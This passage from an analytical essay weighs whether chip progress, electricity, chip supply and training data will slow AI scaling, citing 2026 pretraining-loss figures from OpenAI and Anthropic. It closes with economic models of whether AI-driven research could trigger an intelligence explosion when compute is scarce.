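He lists other gains of the same kind, such as tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked close to the processor. He thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018 apart from such features. He also thinks the remaining gains come from connecting chips better within racks and data centres, and that they will run out in 2026 or 2027.

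The date of 2018 looks too early, because chips kept improving after it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that the H100, released in 2022, is about three times as good as the A100 of 2020. Nvidia's ratings show the same gain in 16-bit arithmetic, so the gain doesn't come from using shorter numbers. However, part of it comes from using more power. The H100 uses 700 watts to the A100's 400, so it does only about 1.8 times as much arithmetic for the same energy. It also costs more.

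A list of used-up ideas also doesn't prove that no others will follow. Dettmers answers that ideas in a mature field are closely related, so each new one mostly refines an old one and adds less. This argument is plausible for chips, where he knows the options in detail. He also applies it to the design of AI models, where the evidence from 2026 supports it less well.

### What equal steps cost

AI researchers have measured how performance depends on compute. They usually track pretraining loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) A typical scaling law has the form

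*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and *A* and *α* are constants. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a simpler version without *E* and found an *α* of about 0.05. Doubling compute then lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

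This supports the third step of the argument, at least for loss. But the law describes a fixed training method, and a better method can reach the same loss with less arithmetic. What matters for progress is *effective* compute:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × share of the chip's capacity used × efficiency of the training method

Dettmers argues that the second factor has stopped growing. His fourth step follows only if the third and fourth factors can't make up for it.

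### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level programs for chips, replied within a week. According to his figures in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), even the best training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity. When models answer users, the share is often below 10%. Fu also notes that the models available in late 2025 were trained on old hardware, and that no one had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips could do.

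Fu's figures leave substantial but limited room for improvement. Raising chip utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply effective compute by five, and no real system reaches 100%. You tells Transformer that releasing a model trained with 100 times more compute every three years would require a fivefold increase in compute each year, which he calls ambitious. At that pace, perfect utilization would provide one extra year of growth. This is another one-time gain, and it hardly changes Dettmers's timetable.

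Fu's other points are stronger. Dettmers treats the gains from 4-bit numbers as already used up, but developers had mostly used them to run models, and Fu expects further savings from using them in training. And if no models had yet come out of the newest clusters, models would keep improving for a while even if chip design stopped.

Fu's points do not rebut the first or third step of the argument. Moving data still takes a lot of time and energy, which is one reason chips use so little of their capacity, and each equal gain still takes more compute than the last. Fu does weaken the claim that designers have run out of ways to improve chips, which also weakens the estimate of how long scaling can last. He also argues for a less demanding goal than Dettmers does. One of his examples is that AI already helps people write fast programs for chips, which shows that it is useful but not that it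 is AGI.

### What happened in 2026

Dettmers wrote that the gains from scaling in 2025 were unimpressive and that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presented a record of the company's pretraining loss, measured on its own code. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures for several later models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

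The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 therefore means a typical probability of *e*^(−0.99), or 37%.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
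| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

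Better chips can't explain such a change. Under the scaling law, the loss *L* falls at a rate of *α* × *g* × (*L* − *E*), where *g* is the growth rate of effective compute. If *g* is constant, the fall slows as *L* approaches *E*, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, *g* must be at least seven times as large. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing at least 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year.

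But the earlier years may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, less than twice the earlier rate.

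OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. The company credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Part of the jump could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some real progress in 2024 and made the later speed-up look larger. The change would not explain the fall during 2026.

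Anthropic's progress has accelerated much less than OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's models on the company's own test fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss fell by 0.018 a year in the first period and by 0.031 a year in the second, about 1.7 times as fast. The two companies use different tests, so only the changes in speed are comparable. Those changes suggest that a sevenfold acceleration is specific to OpenAI, but neither company's record looks like a plateau.

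### What this says about chips

A model's loss doesn't measure how much arithmetic a dollar buys. Loss could still have fallen if chip progress had stopped in 2018, provided that developers bought more chips or found better training methods.

Training methods seem to have mattered a great deal. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their capacity, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times as many operations to train as GPT-4, and they are far more capable.

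A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 39,000 H100s for 90 days, again at a third of their capacity. You estimates that OpenAI already had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, so a training run of this size was nowhere near a physical limit for the industry.

The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that extra computing power was not the reason. Compute still matters, because researchers need it to test new methods. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心.

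Models can also improve without any fall in pretraining loss. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

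The two-year version of Dettmers's prediction runs until December 2027, so nobody can call it wrong yet. He was right that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI before 2026, but wrong to suspect that meaningful improvement might be ending. Later events also fit poorly with his claim that new ideas would add little. However, the figures from Anthropic make more plausible his warning that expensive hardware would become a liability if research and software mattered more than scaling.

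OpenAI's loss can't keep falling at its current pace either. At 0.156 a year, it would drop from 0.732 to zero in less than five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every piece of code with certainty. OpenAI says it doesn't know the lowest possible loss, and that progress will look slower as models approach it, although each small reduction in loss may then improve ability more.

### The least energy a computation can use

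Present-day chips are only one way to compute, and physics sets much wider limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The number of possible states has halved, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for the lost disorder by absorbing heat. The minimum is

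*k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules.

An H100 running at full speed uses 700 watts to perform 990 trillion operations a second, or 7 × 10^(−13) joules per operation. That is enough energy for about 250 million erasures at Landauer's minimum. Even on the generous assumption that one operation requires a thousand erasures, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

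A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 20 gigawatt-hours on H100s at full speed, roughly the electricity that 2,000 American homes use in a year. At Landauer's minimum it would take 80 kilowatt-hours, which the battery of a large electric car can hold.

Real chips will not get close to Landauer's limit. A bit stored with so little energy would flip at random, and charging the wires between circuits takes energy too. Anson Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, that 200-fold gain would take about 19 years. A computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

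The brain is more informative about the limits on computation than Landauer's formula, since it already exists. Dettmers, posting as tim_dettmers, says in an older online comment that the brain runs on about 20 watts and packs its computation far more densely than silicon could. A silicon copy would overheat, and manufacturers can't reliably stack enough layers to build one.

This is a good argument against a silicon brain the size of a human brain, but a weak argument against AGI, because a data centre can be much larger than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so it could be a million times less efficient than a brain and still match 50 of them, if its designers knew how. Dettmers argues that human brains can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a bigger brain in both herself and her baby, but this limit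 doesn't apply to data centres. Brains are physical, so physics permits human intelligence, and his case has to rest on what silicon chips can do at an affordable price.

### How much energy the planet can supply

Sunlight reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere at about 174,000 terawatts, roughly 8,700 times the 20 or so terawatts that people use from all sources. The table shows how long energy use would take to reach various limits if it grew at a steady rate.

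| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by about 1°C | 100 | 233 | 48 | 18 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 1,000 | 349 | 72 | 26 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,700 | 458 | 95 | 35 |
| The sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,545 | 321 | 117 |

Erdil and Besiroglu's thousandfold increase looks optimistic for an economy that stays on Earth. Only about half the sunlight reaches the surface. Panels that turn a fifth of it into electricity couldn't supply 20,000 terawatts even if they covered every continent and ocean. Nuclear power could in principle, but the energy would all end up as heat. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and adding 20,000 more would warm it by about 10°C.

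A lower limit on energy use changes the date only a little. If energy use can grow only a hundredfold, growth of 30% a year reaches the limit in 18 years instead of 26. The economy would then be a hundred times larger, even if output per unit of energy never rose. By the same arithmetic, even a huge increase in energy supply would not sustain explosive growth for long. Using the sun's whole output, more than two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, would extend growth of 30% a year by only 82 years.

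### Becker against growth without end

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues that people in the technology industry who promise superintelligent AI, the settlement of space and the defeat of death treat every such limit as something technology will eventually remove. Kurzweil, for example, extrapolates exponential trends far into the future, but Becker answers that these trends always end. Transistors can't keep shrinking once they are a few atoms across. The Amazon founder Jeff Bezos wants people to move into space because growing energy use will outrun what Earth can supply. Becker replies that moving would only postpone the problem, and the last row of the table supports this.

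Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the limits are too distant to bind soon, and a forecast of transformative AI doesn't depend on growth lasting forever. If energy use grew about 14-fold in a decade, in step with Aschenbrenner's forecast, it would reach 280 terawatts, or 0.16% of the sunlight reaching Earth. Becker's argument is strong against Kurzweil and Bezos, whose visions span centuries or have no end. To rebut a forecast for the 2030s, Becker would have to show that some limit binds within about ten years, and none of the limits in the table does.

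Erdil and Besiroglu's answer also has a gap. It shows that Earth receives enough sunlight for an economy 14 times larger, but not that anyone could build 14 times as many power stations in ten years. Shortages of electrical transformers, copper or chips could constrain an economy that is still very far from the limits of physics.

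## Electricity, chips and training data

To keep expanding, AI developers need more chips each year, buildings to house them, electricity to run them and data to train models on. They can overcome some shortages by spending more money, but they have to wait for others to ease.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by Epoch, reported that the total had passed 15 million.

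Sales growth has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than the seven-month doubling time for all the chips in use. Nine months is the better guide to the next few years, because the total can't grow faster than sales for long and will settle at the same rate if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

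### Electricity

At the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly as much as New York State at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the electricity used by all data centres, including those that do ordinary computing, at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. It projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple. That consumption grew by 50% in 2025, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

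Most warnings of a power shortage concern the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 72% of new AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there. Goldman Sachs warned that a shortage could severely restrict the industry's growth (Fortune, 2025). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called meeting that need a significant challenge.

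Electricity shortages in the United States are local rather than national. The US Energy Information Administration forecasts that national use will rise by less than 5% in two years, from 4,195 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 4,391 in 2027, according to the World Economic Forum. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (August 2026) explains that data centres can arrive in a region faster than power stations, transmission lines and grid connections. Rabobank estimates that a data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build, while the wait for a grid connection is 36 to 84 months.

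New power stations take years too. In *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report that the wait for gas turbines and large transformers has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. They expect the United States to add only about 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at peak times, which must serve homes and factories as well as data centres. Solar farms add less than their rated output because they all produce during the same hours. In Texas, where solar output rose about sevenfold between 2020 and 2025, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour, according to Works in Progress.

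### Will power halt the build-out?

Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Another Epoch article, Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), says American supply will "probably" keep up with demand, mainly because energy costs little compared with chips. Companies that can afford the chips can pay extra for power.

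According to Rabobank, power from on-site generators costs data centres $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 from the grid. Power makes up 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data centre. In the worst case, on-site power costs 83% more than grid power, which raises the total cost by 0.15 × 83%, or about 12%. Many companies would pay that to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

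Data centres can also reduce their demands on the grid. Ostrovsky notes that if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25% through partial shutdowns at peak times, the existing grid could supply another 76 GW. That reduction equals about 22 hours a year of complete shutdown. But the technical problems are hard and the proposals are at an early stage. Some companies also accept less reliable power. Operators traditionally aimed to keep data centres available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Meta aims for 99% at many of its new AI sites, which allows more than three days, and does without backup generators there.

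The main disagreement is about how much on-site power companies can install. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply about 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030. It notes that turbines are scarce, that companies have begun work on only about a fifth of the American projects, and that each site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the American market for on-site power to exceed 50 GW *a year* by 2029. They argue that fuel cells and smaller engines have made the turbine shortage much easier to overcome than many feared. AI would depend mostly on a slow grid under the IEA's forecast and largely avoid it under SemiAnalysis's, but neither forecast implies that construction will stop.

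### Chips and memory

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch, even though sales were growing 2.5-fold a year. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside each processor, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Chipmakers can't relieve these shortages quickly, because a new factory usually takes two to four years to build and equip, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

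Buyers can switch between chip designs more easily than the industry can add factories. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI computing capacity, but Google's, which it designs with Broadcom, are a growing alternative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from more powerful chips. But switching does little to relieve a shortage across the industry, because Google's chips need the same kind of memory as Nvidia's and largely the same factories make both companies' chips.

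Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and chips have improved in both. Counting H100-equivalents therefore understates how much more work the newest chips can do.

Electricity may replace chips as the tighter limit on AI. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov in which hardware limits American AI at 2024 levels of infrastructure, but electricity becomes the limit by 2028.

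### Five more years of growth

A simple calculation shows what five more years at recent rates would require. Suppose AI data centres start from 30 GW at the end of 2025, and each watt does 40% more arithmetic each year, which is the recent trend for leading AI chips. The power they need at the end of 2030 is then

30 GW × (yearly growth in capacity / 1.4)^5

The table also shows the result for a gain of 26% a year, which Epoch AI found for a broader set of chips.

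| Growth in capacity | Capacity after five years | Power needed, 40% efficiency gain | Power needed, 26% efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (doubles every 7 months) | 391 times | 2,180 GW | 3,700 GW |
| 2.5-fold a year (doubles every 9 months) | 98 times | 545 GW | 920 GW |

The United States used an average of 479 GW of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's figures imply that the world will use about 3,600 GW in 2030. Doubling every seven months would therefore take about 60% of the world's electricity by 2030, even with the faster gain in efficiency. Doubling every nine months would take more electricity than the United States used in 2025.

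The same formula can convert a power forecast into the growth in computing it allows. The next table assumes the 40% gain and, for the two American forecasts, that the United States keeps 72% of the world's AI capacity.

| Forecast | World AI power in 2030 | Computing capacity, as a multiple of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA: AI-focused consumption triples | 90 GW | 16 | 15 months |
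| Ostrovsky: US AI needs 100 GW | 139 GW | 25 | 13 months |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues: yearly US additions rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030 | 358 GW | 64 | 10 months |

The SemiAnalysis forecast is probably too high for AI alone, because it includes other data centres. It is also hard to reconcile with the official American forecast, in which average electricity use for all purposes rises by only about 22 GW between 2025 and 2027. Both can be right only if new data centres fill up slowly or run well below capacity.

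None of these forecasts allows computing capacity to keep doubling every seven months until 2030. Growth would slow, but even the IEA's forecast allows 16 times as much capacity as in 2025.

Chip supply is a similar constraint. If AI computing capacity doubled every nine months, it would reach the equivalent of almost 1.5 billion H100 chips by the end of 2030. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, increasing the computing power sold 2.5-fold a year would cost about $10 trillion in 2030, a third of America's current output. Increasing it 3.3-fold a year would cost about $31 trillion, roughly all of that output. Even if AI could earn enough to justify such spending, chip factories would have to expand on a scale that nobody has planned.

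### Building sites and local opposition

Construction is fast; companies have turned empty land into working data centres in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 760,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Meta plans a site almost five times as large for the start of 2028.

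A single site may eventually need more power than it can get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that if past trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, while the largest American power station can generate about 7 GW. Developers could instead train one model at several sites, which would each process part of the data and then combine their results. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres could share a 10 GW training run.

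Sources disagree about how many projects are running late. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says that nearly half of the 12 GW planned in the United States for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that headlines about delays are often overblown, and they expect 21 GW to open that year. The two totals differ so much that the sources can't be counting the same projects.

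Some delays come from local opposition. Residents worry about electricity bills, farmland and pollution, sometimes with good reason. Ostrovsky reports that after xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. The gas can aggravate lung disease. The effect on bills is less clear. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. But between 2020 and 2025, prices rose less than the national average in several states with many data centres.

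The research firm Data Center Watch found that local opposition had delayed or blocked at least 16 data centre projects worth $64 billion, according to Latitude Media, and officials in states such as Georgia and Illinois have turned to moratoria. The five largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, so opposition on this scale seriously hinders construction but does not stop it. Developers can usually move to another county or country, but if many states banned new data centres at once, they would have far fewer options.

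### Training data

Language models learn from text split into tokens, pieces about three-quarters of a word long. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training. They forecast that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is a few years away. Training takes about six operations per token for each number stored in the model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens for each stored number. If *D* is the number of tokens, the model then has *D*/20 stored numbers, and the compute needed is

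*C* = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

For 300 trillion tokens, this gives 2.7 × 10^28 operations, about 270 times as many as recent leading models needed. Training compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate developers would reach this level in about four years. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. Four passes would allow 16 times as much compute, or about two more years of growth. But developers often train small models on far more text than they would under Hoffmann's rule, because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the supply sooner.

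The think tank IFP likewise considers data unlikely to be a meaningful bottleneck before 2030. By then, the supply of power may limit training as much as the supply of text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that data centres of 1 to 5 GW could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations, about the range where text would run short.

A deeper objection is that much human knowledge was never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. An experienced welder can hear when a weld is going wrong, and a good manager knows which colleague to ask, but few people record such things. A model could be trained on every book on welding and still lack the welder's skill, and more text of the same kind would not help.

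One reply is that models can train on synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, because each generation loses more of the rare cases. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers can avoid this damage by adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it. Synthetic data can therefore extend the supply of training data, but it can't reveal facts about the world that no model has learned unless something outside the model checks what it writes.

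Reinforcement learning provides such a check when a program can mark the model's answers, and nobody has to write the solutions first. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without training on human games. A proof checker can likewise mark a model's mathematics.

Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute for each piece of feedback. In pretraining, a model gets a correction after every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The method also works best where checking an answer is fast and cheap. A computer can test a program in seconds, but finding out whether a drug works or a business plan succeeds can take years. AI's record in 2026 fits this pattern, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slower progress in work that calls for judgment.

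### What caps growth and what delays it

Chips and memory are the tightest limit for the next two years or so, because more money can't make a factory open much sooner. Limited electricity mainly adds expense and delay. Developers can pay for on-site power, build elsewhere, or accept less reliable operation, but on current forecasts they still can't keep doubling computing capacity every seven months through 2030. Local opposition mostly delays projects or moves them elsewhere, but it could cap total capacity if governments made it national policy.

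The supply of text limits only one way of training models. When a computer can check the answers, developers can use more compute in place of more text, which requires more chips and power. Other answers, such as whether a drug works, can be checked only through real-world experience. Training is then limited by how quickly AI can gain that experience, and a larger data centre does little to speed up a drug trial.

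## Whether AI can speed up AI research when compute is scarce

On current forecasts, the supply of power and chips will grow more slowly between now and 2030 than it has since 2022. Better training methods can make up for some of the missing hardware, and AI now does a growing share of the work to find them. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. Some advocates expect this loop to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which software improves faster and faster on existing chips. Critics reply that AI research consists largely of experiments that need chips, so even a million clever AI researchers would be held back by a shortage of them.

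### The equation of idea production

Growth economists describe research with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones of Stanford University in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *S*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the level of software. If it doubles, developers need half as much compute to reach a given ability. *S* is research effort. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

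Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software, *S*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If *β* is above zero and the research team stays the same size, growth slows as *A* rises. The team has to expand to keep growth steady, as research teams have in most industries.

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *S* can rise even if nobody builds another chip. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts this gain at about threefold a year. If AI does all the research and *S* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress then accelerates only if *λ* exceeds *β*.

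The table shows one case on each side of the line, both starting when software is improving threefold a year.

| | *λ* = 0.75, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the first doubling | 7.0 months | 7.6 months | 8.3 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 1.5 months | 7.6 months | 39 months |
| Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |

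When *λ* is 0.75 and *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after 3.6 years, which no real quantity does. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and say that friction normally turns it into an S-curve. But nobody knows at what level AI research would slow down.

*λ* and *β* are hard to measure separately, but past growth rates give a rough idea of their ratio. Growth stays steady only if *S*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*, so *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take software and research effort to have each roughly tripled every year. That puts the ratio at about 1, the threshold between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down, so a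 small error in either figure could change which outcome the estimate predicts.

### Researchers without experiments

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split it into research compute *K* and intellectual labour *L*, and combine them with a standard formula:

*S* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

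Here *γ* is the weight on compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The next table shows how much research effort grows when labour multiplies and compute stays the same, with equal weights on the two.

| Labour multiplied by | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

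If *σ* is 0.5, multiplying labour by a million can at most double research effort, because the researchers run out of compute for experiments. If *σ* is 2, they find ways around the shortage, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

The condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on *σ*:

- If *σ* is above 1, progress accelerates when *λ* > *β*, as before.
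- If *σ* is exactly 1, it accelerates when (1−*γ*)*λ* > *β*. This is harder to satisfy, because only labour's share of the work grows.
- If *σ* is below 1, it accelerates only when *β* is negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative *β* implausible because it would let a fixed team of human researchers set off an explosion without any help from AI. The objection from scarce compute therefore requires *σ* to be below 1, while defenders need it to be above 1, or close enough to 1 for *λ* to compensate.

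### What four labs' spending shows

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu assembled yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. They assume each lab buys the cheapest mix of people and compute that gets its research done. If labs buy far more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, they can evidently substitute compute for researchers.

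In their baseline specification, *σ* is 2.58, meaning that labs use 2.58% more compute per researcher when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour are therefore substitutes, so an explosion on existing chips is at least possible.

Their alternative specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models:

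experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000. Including this factor lowers the estimate of *σ* to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, experiments and labour would be perfect complements, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

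The estimates diverge because calculations became much cheaper relative to salaries, while full-size experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast. Over these years, labs spent a shrinking share of their money on people. On the baseline view, which uses the price of a calculation, labs were switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. On the view that uses the price of a full-size experiment, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on an input even as its relative price rose, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

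The underlying disagreement is about whether small experiments predict how well a new idea will work in a large model. If they don't, researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, and each experiment uses more of a lab's chips with every larger generation of models. Reliable small tests would avoid that increase.

The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio does no harm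 if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

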